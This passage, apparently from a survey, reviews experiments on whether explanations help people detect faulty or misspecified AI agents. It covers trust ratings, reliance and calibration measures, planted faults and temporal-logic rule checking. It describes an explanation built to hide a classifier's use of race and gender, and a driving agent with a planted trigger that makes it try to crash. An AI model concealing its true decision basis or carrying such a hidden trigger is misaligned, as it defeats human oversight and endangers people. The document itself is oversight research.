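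The results supported all four of the study's hypotheses:

- People with the images identified the cause of failure more often, in 65% of cases against 27%. The figures were 86% and 33% when someone had moved an essential object, but only 27% and 3% when someone had removed a non-essential one.
- They were more satisfied with the information they received (*p* ≈ 0.004).
- They reported higher trust (*p* ≈ 0.03).
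- They reported a lower mental workload (*p* ≈ 0.0001), though they took about as long over each scenario as the control group.

The first result is good evidence that the images helped, though an image of the kitchen the agent expected comes close to showing the answer. The result about trust is harder to count as a success. Every agent in the study failed at its task or did it badly, and the people who saw the images learned more about how easily the agents failed. Someone who learns that a robot can't make coffee once the milk has moved has a reason to trust it less.

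These ratings can be read more charitably. The satisfaction questions asked about the error reports, meaning the snapshots and images, and the trust items refer to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the reports rather than the robot. It can also be reasonable to rely more on a machine once you know when it fails, because you can check that the milk is in its place. Singh and colleagues hope that people will use explanations in this way. Or participants may have given the robot credit for a clear explanation. Ratings of an agent that worked would have helped to separate these possibilities. The fault was in what the agents had learned to do, not in their reward, so the study provides little direct evidence about wrong objectives.

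### An accurate explanation that misleads

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to raise trust in an untrustworthy classifier that predicts whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a classifier should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built the classifier to use race and gender and ignore the two facts the students wanted. They also built three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that matched the classifier's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases.

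In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned all four facts. When the explanation left out all four, 70% said yes, and when it mentioned only the two that the students approved of, 88% did. These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the difference is large.

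Such explanations can exist because some facts about a person can stand in for others. In the simplest case, from one of Lakkaraju and Bastani's proofs, a permitted feature $x_1$ always has the same value as a prohibited feature $x_2$. The classifier *B* uses the prohibited one and the explanation *E* uses the permitted one:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

The two agree on every case, so the explanation has perfect fidelity, the usual measure of how well an explanation matches a model, but it is wrong about what the model uses. A description of the reward the lava robot's designer intended would also have perfect fidelity on lava-free maps.

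The students' written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules, so they were looking for the right fault, but the explanation hid it. Six other students could explore several explanations interactively, and only one trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that people are harder to fool when they can ask how the predictions vary by race.

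Lakkaraju and Bastani's question about deployment is better than a general trust item because it has a right answer for this classifier. But the study did not include a sound classifier, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often people wrongly reject a sound one.

### The same rise in trust for sound and faulty systems

A hypothetical example shows how much a study can miss when it reports only a rise in trust. Suppose people rate robots on a five-point scale and accept any robot they rate above 3.5. The acceptance rates below assume that ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

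| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in sound robots | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean trust in faulty robots | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sound robots accepted | 54% | 76% |
| Faulty robots accepted | 31% | 54% |

Trust rises by 0.6 for both sound and faulty robots, so the difference between them is unchanged. Sensitivity is also unchanged (*d′* is 0.6 in both columns), and people now accept faulty robots as often as they used to accept sound ones. A study that included only one kind of robot, or averaged the two, would still report a clear improvement.

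Overall accuracy may hide this too. If half the robots are faulty, accuracy only falls from 62% to 61%. If one in ten is faulty, it rises from 55% to 73%, because accepting more robots is usually correct when most of them are sound.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real decisions. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance on an AI's advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

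### Measuring what people do with advice

Researchers can avoid some of the ambiguity of ratings by recording whether people followed a system's advice and whether they should have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that did this and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should. Researchers commonly count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance.

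Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone who accepts right advice may have held the same opinion already. They therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two shares. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to right advice after starting with a wrong answer:

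$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\#(\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right})}{\#(\text{first answer wrong, advice right})}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a right answer in the face of wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\#(\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right})}{\#(\text{first answer right, advice wrong})}$$

Both would be 1 for someone who always knew when to listen.

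Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39% (*p* = 0.05), while RSR did not change significantly (72% to 69%). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not just following the AI more often, because that would have lowered RSR significantly.

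The data don't clearly show whether the highlighting improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. With the highlighting, people switched to right advice 9.3 percentage points more often and to wrong advice 2.4 points more often, a difference of 6.9 points. Each of the four switching rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 6.9-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points if the errors are independent.

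The highlighting in this experiment had no significant effect on trust, but participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Higher trust ratings therefore went with a greater readiness to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off for explanations that included examples, which produced a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features but a lower RSR than no explanation.

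Schemmer and colleagues' measures, RAIR and RSR, have a serious gap when applied to misspecified objectives, because they exclude every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. Suppose someone watches the lava robot on ordinary maps, decides that it is sound, and then reads an explanation that supports this view. The person and the explanation are both wrong, but neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case, although the simpler measure of over-reliance does. This is probably one of the most common ways people miss a wrong objective.

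Asking people for an answer before they see advice may also change the result. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already thought about a case may be less inclined to follow wrong advice, or may stick to their first answer. A user who receives a robot and its explanation has not given a first answer.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Calibration measures require people to say how sure they are of each answer. Let $c_i$ be a person's confidence in answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy:

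$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (c_i-y_i)=\bar c-\bar y$$

Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 60% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.2. But opposite errors can cancel out, so someone who gets half the answers right still gets the ideal score of 0 if they have no confidence in their right answers and complete confidence in their wrong ones.

The Brier score squares each error so that this can't happen:

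$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The person with exactly the wrong confidence gets 1, the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Researchers can also measure discrimination, which is whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones:

$$D=\bar c_{\text{right}}-\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$$

Explanations often seem to do little to improve calibration. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of retrieved passages, a language model's explanations, or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. Explanations alone produced lower confidence than retrieved passages did, but for both right and wrong judgments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were generally more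 accurate when they were more confident, but found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected this relationship.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence also depended on how uncertain a model's explanation sounded. The researchers then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence. This could help when a model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong, but it would not help with the lava robot, because nothing in the robot's reward marks the weight for lava as doubtful.

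A well-calibrated inspector can also miss every fault. Suppose one robot in ten is faulty, and an inspector accepts every robot with 90% confidence. He is right 90% of the time, so his overconfidence is 0 and his Brier score is 0.090, but he never finds a faulty robot. A second inspector rejects 80% of the faulty robots and 10% of the sound ones. She is right 89% of the time and always reports 89% confidence. Her overconfidence is also 0, and her Brier score is 0.098, which is slightly worse than his.

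It helps to ask inspectors for the probability that each robot is faulty instead of their confidence in the verdict. The first inspector would say 10% every time and still score 0.090. If the second inspector is well calibrated, she would say about 47% for the robots she rejects and 2% for those she accepts, and her score would improve to 0.062. Researchers would still need to report hit and false-alarm rates, because an average over mostly sound robots gives little weight to the faulty ones.

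Measuring calibration also requires many judgments, while someone deciding whether to deploy a system may make only one. The result depends on the test cases too. For example, people may be well calibrated when judging a robot on grass and dirt but confidently wrong when judging it on lava.

### What ratings are still good for

Trust ratings predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. This is useful to a developer whose users keep rejecting a sound system. But people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, so raising the ratings might partly involve discouraging people from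 checking.

Ratings can also show that people can't follow an explanation, as with Kasenberg and colleagues' barely translated formulas, or that it takes too much effort to read. An auditor will struggle to check a hundred reward functions if the explanations are exhausting. A follow-up question about people's reasons can be more useful than the rating itself, as it was with the law students. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers routinely adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a proper basis in survey design, and warn that small changes in wording may affect the answers. But they too would keep ratings alongside measures of what people do.

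Trust ratings are more informative when participants rate both sound and faulty systems. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses this comparison to test a popular trust questionnaire, on the hypothesis that people will give a trustworthy system higher scores than an untrustworthy one. A study of explanations can make the same comparison by planting a fault in some of the agents that participants rate.

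## Experiments with a fault planted in the agent

Researchers who plant a fault in an agent can ask people to find it and check whether their answers are right. This is closer to detecting a misspecified objective than predicting the agent's moves or reporting trust in it. But the researchers also choose which fault to plant, what to tell people about it and what else to show them, and each of these choices can make an explanation look more useful than it would be to someone checking a real system.

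### An agent that cannot see its own ship

In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens from behind barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained one agent to play normally and a second agent that could not see the part of the screen containing its ship. The second agent needed 160 million game steps of training but scored almost as well as the first. The fault was in its perception, not its reward, since both agents were trained to get a high score.

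The explanations were counterfactual images, like those in the Pacman experiment, with an extra picture highlighting what had changed from the original screenshot. Half of the participants saw real frames, called nearest neighbours. A program searched 25 million stored frames for those in which the agent had taken a different action, and chose the one that the agent represented most similarly to the original.

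The other participants saw generated images. The generator draws a scene from a compressed description of it and from the agent's probabilities for each action. Training removes from the description anything that would give the action away, so the generator has to rely on the probabilities for that part of the picture. To make a counterfactual, the program starts at the agent's internal representation of the scene, $z_s$, and looks for the nearest point at which the agent would prefer a different action $a'$:

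$$z^*=\arg\min_z \lVert z-z_s\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(a\mid z)=a'$$

It then redraws the scene from the old description and the new probabilities.

Sixty people took part, 30 with each type of image. About half were undergraduates, and none were experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. Then they said which agent was faulty, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After a tutorial, they went through 20 screenshots with explanations, ten from each agent in random order, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks for each agent and answered the same two questions again.

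| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images: after the videos | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 |
| Generated images: after the explanations | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours: after the videos | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 |
| Nearest neighbours: after the explanations | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 |

The gain with generated images is unlikely to be luck. Because the same people answered twice, the test compares how many changed their answers in each direction. The totals imply that between 10 and 13 people switched to the right agent and at most 3 switched away, which puts *p* between 0.002 and 0.02.

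The fall with nearest neighbours was not significant (*p* = 0.14), but in one passage Olson and colleagues report that nearest neighbours significantly helped people find the faulty agent (*p* = 0.0009). That second value matches a test of whether the three answer counts changed at all, and most of the change was a rise in "can't tell" answers from 2 to 7.

None of the 60 participants identified the agent's flaw after watching the videos. Random guessing would have produced about seven correct answers, so participants apparently favoured the other options, perhaps because it is hard to believe that an agent could play so well without seeing itself. After the explanations, 18 of the 30 people shown generated images (60%) identified the flaw, as did 5 of the 30 shown nearest neighbours (17%). A third of those who picked the right agent with the help of generated images were still wrong about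 its flaw.

All 60 participants called the explanations useful, including the 16 who failed to pick the faulty agent after studying nearest neighbours. Some of those 16 also complained that the images were confusing. A study that asked only for opinions would have found no difference between the two types of image.

### How the set-up helped

Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and Olson and colleagues described the fault to them as a malfunction in the agent's sensors. Someone checking a robot before using it would have to consider its sensors, its training and its reward, as well as the possibility that nothing is wrong. The list of four blind spots narrowed the participants' search further, but it didn't give the answer away after they had watched the videos.

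Everyone saw the videos first and the explanations second. By the second attempt, people had thought about the question once and spent at least ten minutes on the screenshots, so extra time and practice may account for part of the gain. A group that studied the same screenshots without counterfactuals would have shown how much. The nearest-neighbour group is a partial substitute, because its members went through the same steps and did not improve. The final difference between the groups, 90% against 47%, would rarely arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.0003). But if nearest neighbours made people do worse, this difference overstates the benefit of generated images over no explanation.

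The chart probably helped too. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of ticking "ship" on any one screenshot for the normal agent and a 40% chance for the blind one. If they saw one screenshot for each agent and settled ties with a coin toss, they would correctly pick the blind agent 60% of the time. With ten for each, added up in a chart, they would do so 81% of the time. Olson and colleagues introduced the chart because people in preliminary trials were overwhelmed when they could go back through all the material, and several participants said it had strongly influenced their answers. A real inspection tool could well include such a chart, but the 90% reflects the images and the chart together.

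The researchers also tried several faults before settling on this one. An agent that could not see half of the screen played only in the other half, and an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, so people could spot both by watching. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. With the aliens hidden, no agent learned to play well. Selecting a fault that viewers tend to miss is reasonable in a test of explanations, but it keeps the starting score low and leaves a lot of room for improvement. (The videos were not quite useless. Across both groups, 36 people picked the right agent after watching them and 19 the wrong one, which is slightly better than chance.)

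This fault also suited the generated images unusually well. The blind agent's choices can't depend on where its ship is, so the ship's position belongs to the compressed description, which the generator keeps the same when it redraws the scene. The ship therefore stayed in place in every generated image for this agent. Nearest neighbours came from other moments of play, in which the ship had often moved, and this hid what people needed to notice. The nearest neighbours were real frames, and 30 people in a separate test rated real frames 4.97 out of 6 for realism, against 4.00 for generated images. For this task, leaving irrelevant things unchanged evidently mattered more than looking real.

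Two smaller details may also have made the fault easier to detect. Olson and colleagues raised a parameter of the generator from its usual value of 50 to 100 for the blind agent, so that its images would show visible changes. Both worked examples in the tutorial, one from the game and one about a self-driving car, included a change in the position of the agent's own vehicle, which may have taught people to look for that change.

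The 90% result therefore applies to images that reveal when an agent ignores something, tested on an agent that did ignore something. It does not cover altered rewards like those of the Pacman agents. This kind of generator would also be of little use for the lava robot, because it learns to produce images from recordings of the agent at work. If those recordings show only grass and dirt, it cannot produce images of lava.

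### From picking one of two to judging one

Signal detection theory allows a rough conversion from a choice between two agents to a verdict on one. In a two-way choice the viewer compares two impressions, one from each agent, and picks the more suspicious. The standard model assumes that both impressions vary independently by the same amount, which gives

$$d'=\sqrt2\;z\big(P(\text{correct})\big)$$

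If "can't tell" counts as wrong, *d′* rose from 0.24 to 1.81 with generated images and fell from 0.48 to −0.12 with nearest neighbours. If it counts as half right, the gain with generated images is about the same, from 0.42 to 1.96. Having only 30 people creates more uncertainty than the choice of scoring. A score of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of about 73% to 98%, and so with a *d′* of roughly 0.9 to 2.9.

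A *d′* of 1.81 is much less impressive when people see one agent at a time. Someone with this sensitivity and no bias toward accepting or rejecting agents would reject 82% of faulty agents and 18% of sound ones. To reject 90% of the faulty ones, the same person would have to be more suspicious of every agent, and would then reject about 30% of the sound ones.

The 90% in the experiment is thus not a hit rate, and there is no false-alarm rate to go with it, because nobody judged the normal agent by itself. Still, it is instructive to be generous and assume a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Suppose one agent in 50 is faulty. Out of 1,000 agents, people would then reject 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 196 of the 980 sound ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

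$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.2}\approx0.084$$

or about 8%. With the 30% false-alarm rate that goes with a *d′* of 1.81, it would be 6%. For half of all alarms to be correct, people would have to keep the false-alarm rate below 2% while still catching 90% of the faults, which requires a *d′* of about 3.4.

An explanation with these error rates could still be useful. Of the 786 agents that people accept in this example, only 2 are faulty, so acceptance lowers the chance of a fault from one in 50 to about one in 390. This is useful if someone can examine the 214 rejected agents more closely. It is much less useful if every rejection means an engineer has to retrain a working robot, or if people learn from 196 false alarms to ignore later ones.

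The rarity of faults also affects how people ought to judge, and this is where telling participants about the fault matters most. Take someone with a *d′* of 1.81 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If this person knows that half of all agents are faulty, the best policy is the unbiased one, with 82% hits and 18% false alarms. If only one agent in 50 is faulty, the best policy is to reject an agent only when the evidence is overwhelming:

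$$H=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}-\frac{\ln 49}{d'}\right)\approx0.11$$

where Φ turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. The person now catches 11% of the faults, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. The explanation is the same and so is the person's ability to use it, but the hit rate has dropped by about 70 percentage points because of a belief about how common faults are. (If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is the unbiased one again.) Real people won't follow this formula exactly, but someone who has no reason to suspect a fault is likely to need more convincing than a participant who knows that there is one.

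### Looking for faults with a routine

People who know that something is wrong may also see faults where there are none. Some evidence on this comes from experiments with after-action review, a debriefing routine that the US Army devised to assess soldiers' decisions. Its users review what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what they learned.

In 2021 Dodge, Khanna and colleagues reported two studies of a version of the routine for people who assess AI agents. In the second study they also varied whether the explanation drew on the agent's own model of how the game would continue. Participants said the routine helped them organise their thoughts, and those who could see the agent's predictions showed that some were false. But neither study compared the routine with working without it.

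*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. The participants looked for problems in an agent that played a simplified battle in StarCraft 2, a game in which players buy troops and send them against each other. They all saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the game states it expected to follow and its estimated chances of winning. At each of two points in the game, 33 people worked through the review questions, and the other 32 explored the diagram freely. Because everyone saw the explanation, the experiment measures only the benefit of the routine.

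The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent expected to face two troops of a certain type in the next round, although its opponent had only one building to produce them, which could make only one per round. The faults had arisen naturally, but Khanna and colleagues selected them and exaggerated those that were too small to notice, so the experiment falls between planting faults and collecting existing ones.

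People who used the routine found 23% of the ten faults on average (about 2.3), and the others found 8% (about 0.8), a roughly threefold difference. The paper's summary describes the first group as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio. People who used the routine also submitted about twice as many reports (13.2 per person against 6.3), which would turn up more faults even without better judgement. However, 18% of their reports matched a known fault, against 12% for the others, so the routine does seem to have improved people's judgement, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (*p* = 0.046).

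Even with the routine, more than four reports in five matched none of the ten known faults. The instructions probably contributed to this. Khanna and colleagues told all participants that the agent was going to lose, that their job was to find problems in its play, and that anything they thought was a problem was a problem. Some of the unmatched reports may also have described real faults that were not among the ten.

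### Agents that are faulty by degrees

Comparing a single pair of agents cannot show how large a fault has to be before people notice it. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where testers make small random changes to a program to see whether their tests catch them. They trained an agent to play a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player needs four in a row on a nine-by-four board. They then made mutants by copying the agent and adding random noise to one layer of each copy's neural network. They chose five of the 24 mutants, spread fairly evenly in strength from nearly as good as the original to very poor.

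Ten people watched the six agents play each other, with three kinds of chart showing how each agent scored the available moves. They thought aloud as they ranked the agents from best to worst. Two got the whole order right. Seven put the best agent first and seven put the worst one last, but only three correctly placed either of the two in the middle. On average, people's rankings were off by about four places in total, compared with nearly twelve for a random order.

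This is good performance, but the study had no group without the charts, and people could also learn a lot from seeing who won. The useful part of the design is a measure that Dodge and colleagues call explanation resolution, by analogy with microscopes. It is the smallest difference between two agents that an explanation allows people to see. The mutants differed in skill but were all trying to win, so the results don't carry over to objectives, though the method could. Researchers could train a series of lava robots with penalties for lava of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 points and find the penalty at which people with a given explanation begin to object. This would be more informative than one success rate for one fault.

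Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) gave their agents more specific weaknesses. According to Rachum and colleagues, the study used agents with controlled deficits in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and participants worked out from short visual summaries what each agent could and could not do. The summaries showed moments that stood out for how often they occurred, how uncertain or predictable they were, or how far they contradicted expectations. Asking about strengths as well as weaknesses, instead of announcing a malfunction, lets participants reasonably conclude that an agent is fine and lets researchers see how often people report a weakness that is not there.

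### Letting people choose what to see

In the experiments with Space Invaders and Frogger, a program decided which moments people saw. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let the viewer decide. Their system holds a library of recorded clips of an agent, in this case a car on a four-lane motorway. From drop-down menus, the user chooses how a clip should start, how it should end and what should change or stay constant in between. The system translates these choices into temporal logic and returns clips that fit. For instance, the request for a clip that starts in lane 1 behind another car, and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4, becomes

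$$(\text{lane 1}\wedge\text{behind})\wedge X(\text{behind}\;U\;\text{lane 4})$$

where *X* means "from the next frame on". In a first test, people recruited online with no background in logic matched clips, descriptions and queries correctly about 90% of the time on four of six multiple-choice questions.

For the main test the researchers planted a fault with a trigger. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then a different policy took over and tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI looked for the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks out the most important moments by itself. Nobody worked without an explanation. (The human study dates from before 2025, since an earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), already describes it.)

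Four of the eight ASQ-IT users ended with the exact trigger, as did one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With so few people, a difference of this size would arise by chance more than half the time. Amitai and colleagues put more weight on how people's answers changed. Participants first watched two clips of this agent and listed their hypotheses before using either system. The ASQ-IT group averaged 1.0 out of 3 on these hypotheses and the HIGHLIGHTS group 2.0. After using the systems, they averaged 1.88 and 1.4. But groups that start with unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average. The scoring added to this effect, because someone who first listed the right trigger alongside a wrong one earned 2 points, then had to choose a single final answer, which could only raise or lower their score by a point.

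The interviews support ASQ-IT more strongly than the scores do. Its users tested their ideas by asking for specific clips. One suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2, so they asked for clips of that, then for clips of the car above others in different lanes, and also ruled out lane 2 alone. HIGHLIGHTS users could only wait for a relevant clip to appear, and three of the five abandoned the correct hypothesis for a vaguer one. One of them said that even a hundred videos would not help, because they kept showing the same behaviour and the task was to refute an idea.

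Of these planted faults, this one is the most like a misspecified objective, because the car pursues a bad goal once the second policy takes over. But the researchers told participants about that goal before the search began, so participants only had to find out when the car tries to crash. They didn't have to discover that it tries to crash or decide whether to object. When an objective is wrong in real use, discovering the bad goal may be the hardest part.

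The menus would also limit a user who suspects a problem with lava. An expert chooses in advance which features people can ask about, and someone who forgot to include lava in the reward may also leave it off the menu. If lava is on the menu but appears in none of the recorded clips, the system has nothing to show, though the user would still learn that nobody has seen the robot near lava.

### Where the answer key comes from

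The usual argument for planting faults is that without it, researchers have no list of faults to check people's answers against. This argument is strong for hit rates, because calculating the share of faults people found requires a complete list, and planting the faults is the surest way to get one. Rachum and colleagues add that a fixed set of planted faults allows a fair comparison between explanation methods, because each method is tested on the same faults.

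But there are other ways to get at least part of an answer key. Khanna and colleagues wrote scripts that searched the agent's predictions for anything the game's rules make impossible, then checked the results by hand. This works wherever some errors can be recognised objectively. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), participants reported decisions by an agent that seemed abnormal to them. Because these might include faults that nobody had planted, other people reviewed each report to decide whether the behaviour really was abnormal. The experimenters could then calculate the share of abnormal decisions that participants found and the share of reports that were mistaken. Dodge and colleagues got the key for their ranking task by having every pair of agents play 1,000 games.

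That last case also shows that the answer key can depend on how researchers measure performance, even when they planted the faults themselves. The fourth-placed agent beat the fifth-placed agent in 592 of their 1,000 games, but against an opponent that moved at random, the fifth-placed agent won 81% of its games and the fourth-placed agent won 73%. A participant who ranked the fifth-placed agent higher was therefore wrong according to the tournament, even though the games against the random opponent supported that order.

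Planting a fault in one agent also does not establish that the other agent is sound. Olson and colleagues did not plant a fault in the normal Space Invaders agent, but it may still have had weaknesses. A participant who picked it as the faulty one because it really did something foolish would be counted as wrong. This problem matters more for rewards, where errors are common even in published work by experienced engineers. To measure false alarms properly, researchers need to check that the sound agents are sound as carefully as they design the faulty ones.

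Researchers can keep an answer key and still change the other features of these experiments. They can plant a fault without announcing it, show agents one at a time, and include many that are sound. They can give the explanation to a random half of participants from the start, rather than comparing people's first attempts with their second. They can fix the list of faults before anyone adjusts the explanation method, and include some that the method is not especially suited to reveal. They can also measure the effect of a warning by telling some participants that an agent may be faulty and telling others nothing. Olson and colleagues, Khanna and colleagues, and Amitai and colleagues all told every participant to look for a fault, so their data cannot show how many people would have noticed one unprompted. These changes would not establish whether planted faults resemble the ones that engineers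 make by accident.

Such a study would need more people, or more judgements from each person. If 30 people each judge one sound agent and 6 of them reject it, the measured false-alarm rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. Across that range, if one agent in 50 is faulty and people detect 90% of faulty agents, between 5% and 19% of alarms would be correct.

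## Experiments in which people check written rules

A written rule can serve as its own explanation, since people can read it to learn what a robot must do. Researchers often give this as a reason for writing rules in temporal logic. They can test the idea by writing some rules that achieve the intended goal and some that do not, then asking people to tell them apart. The researchers plant the faults, as in the Space Invaders experiment, but people judge one rule at a time and many of the rules are sound, so the results can show false alarms as well as misses.

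The two main experiments use signal temporal logic, which adds numbers to "always" and "eventually": thresholds for measured quantities and windows of time. Take a hypothetical robot that starts on square (1, 1) of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach a flag on (9, 9) within 30 steps. An opponent stands still on (5, 5) and catches the robot if it comes within one square, diagonals included. Someone writes this rule:

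$$F_{[0,30]}(x=9\wedge y=9)\;\wedge\;G_{[0,30]}\,\neg(x=5\wedge y=5)$$

The rule requires the robot to reach the flag's square within the first 30 steps and to stay off the opponent's square throughout those steps. It is invalid because the opponent can catch the robot on nine squares and the rule keeps the robot off only one of them, so a robot can obey the rule and still lose. The fault is in a norm, as it was with the shopping robot that could leave with unpaid goods.

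### Rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults rules of this kind for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Most came from a volunteer pool open to the general public, and some from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. Each case gave a map and a rule, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win. People could answer that the rule was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plans would satisfy it and lose.

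The rule appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, much as Kasenberg and colleagues' participants had preferred ordinary English, but neither the format nor the rule's length or nesting made a significant difference to accuracy. So unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle, even though several people complained about them. A reader who understands every word of "at no time is the robot on square (5, 5)" still has to work out where else the robot might go.

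On average, people judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

People usually judged valid rules correctly, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed the team to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, and they cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information. For someone checking a robot's rules, accepting a faulty rule is worse than rejecting a valid one, because it lets the fault through.

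These figures don't give a proper hit rate, because the three-way question tests both whether people notice a fault and whether they can name it. A participant who correctly rejected a rule but picked the wrong reason presumably scored nothing, so people may have rejected more invalid rules than their scores show.

Thirteen of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, rating themselves at least 4 out of 5. (Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading participants' comments, since a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.) People with more familiarity scored higher, but the correlation was a modest 0.28. The familiar group was very confident, and about equally so whether its answers were right or wrong, though with only 13 people a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right. A manager could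 not have used either group's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers had supported the claim that temporal logic is easy to interpret. They searched one bibliographic database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited research on people to support their methods, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the much larger count by Suh and colleagues (including Siu), in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI reported a human test.

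### Asking people for examples

If people approve a rule because they stop thinking too early, making them think for longer might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu also worked on, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A robot had to reach its goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any of its opponents, which never moved. Each person judged whether each of ten rules was valid or invalid, and the rules' operators were written as words.

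A control group read the rules and answered. The other two groups first had to draw routes for the robot. They could call a rule valid only after drawing three routes that followed it and led to a win, and invalid only after drawing one that followed it and led to a loss. In one of these groups the software rejected any route that broke the rule, and in the other it accepted every route.

| | People analysed | Accuracy | Time (minutes) |
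|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 13 | 62% | 20 |
| Routes, unchecked | 15 | 66% | 36 |
| Routes, checked | 15 | 67% | 40 |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy was 65%. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the five-point gap between the first and last rows is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

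Many people could not reliably draw a route that obeyed the rule. In the unchecked group, 34% of routes broke it, and in the checked group the software rejected 108 of 506 routes. When the rule was valid, people who gave the right verdict were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who gave the wrong one, but when the rule was invalid, the reverse was true.

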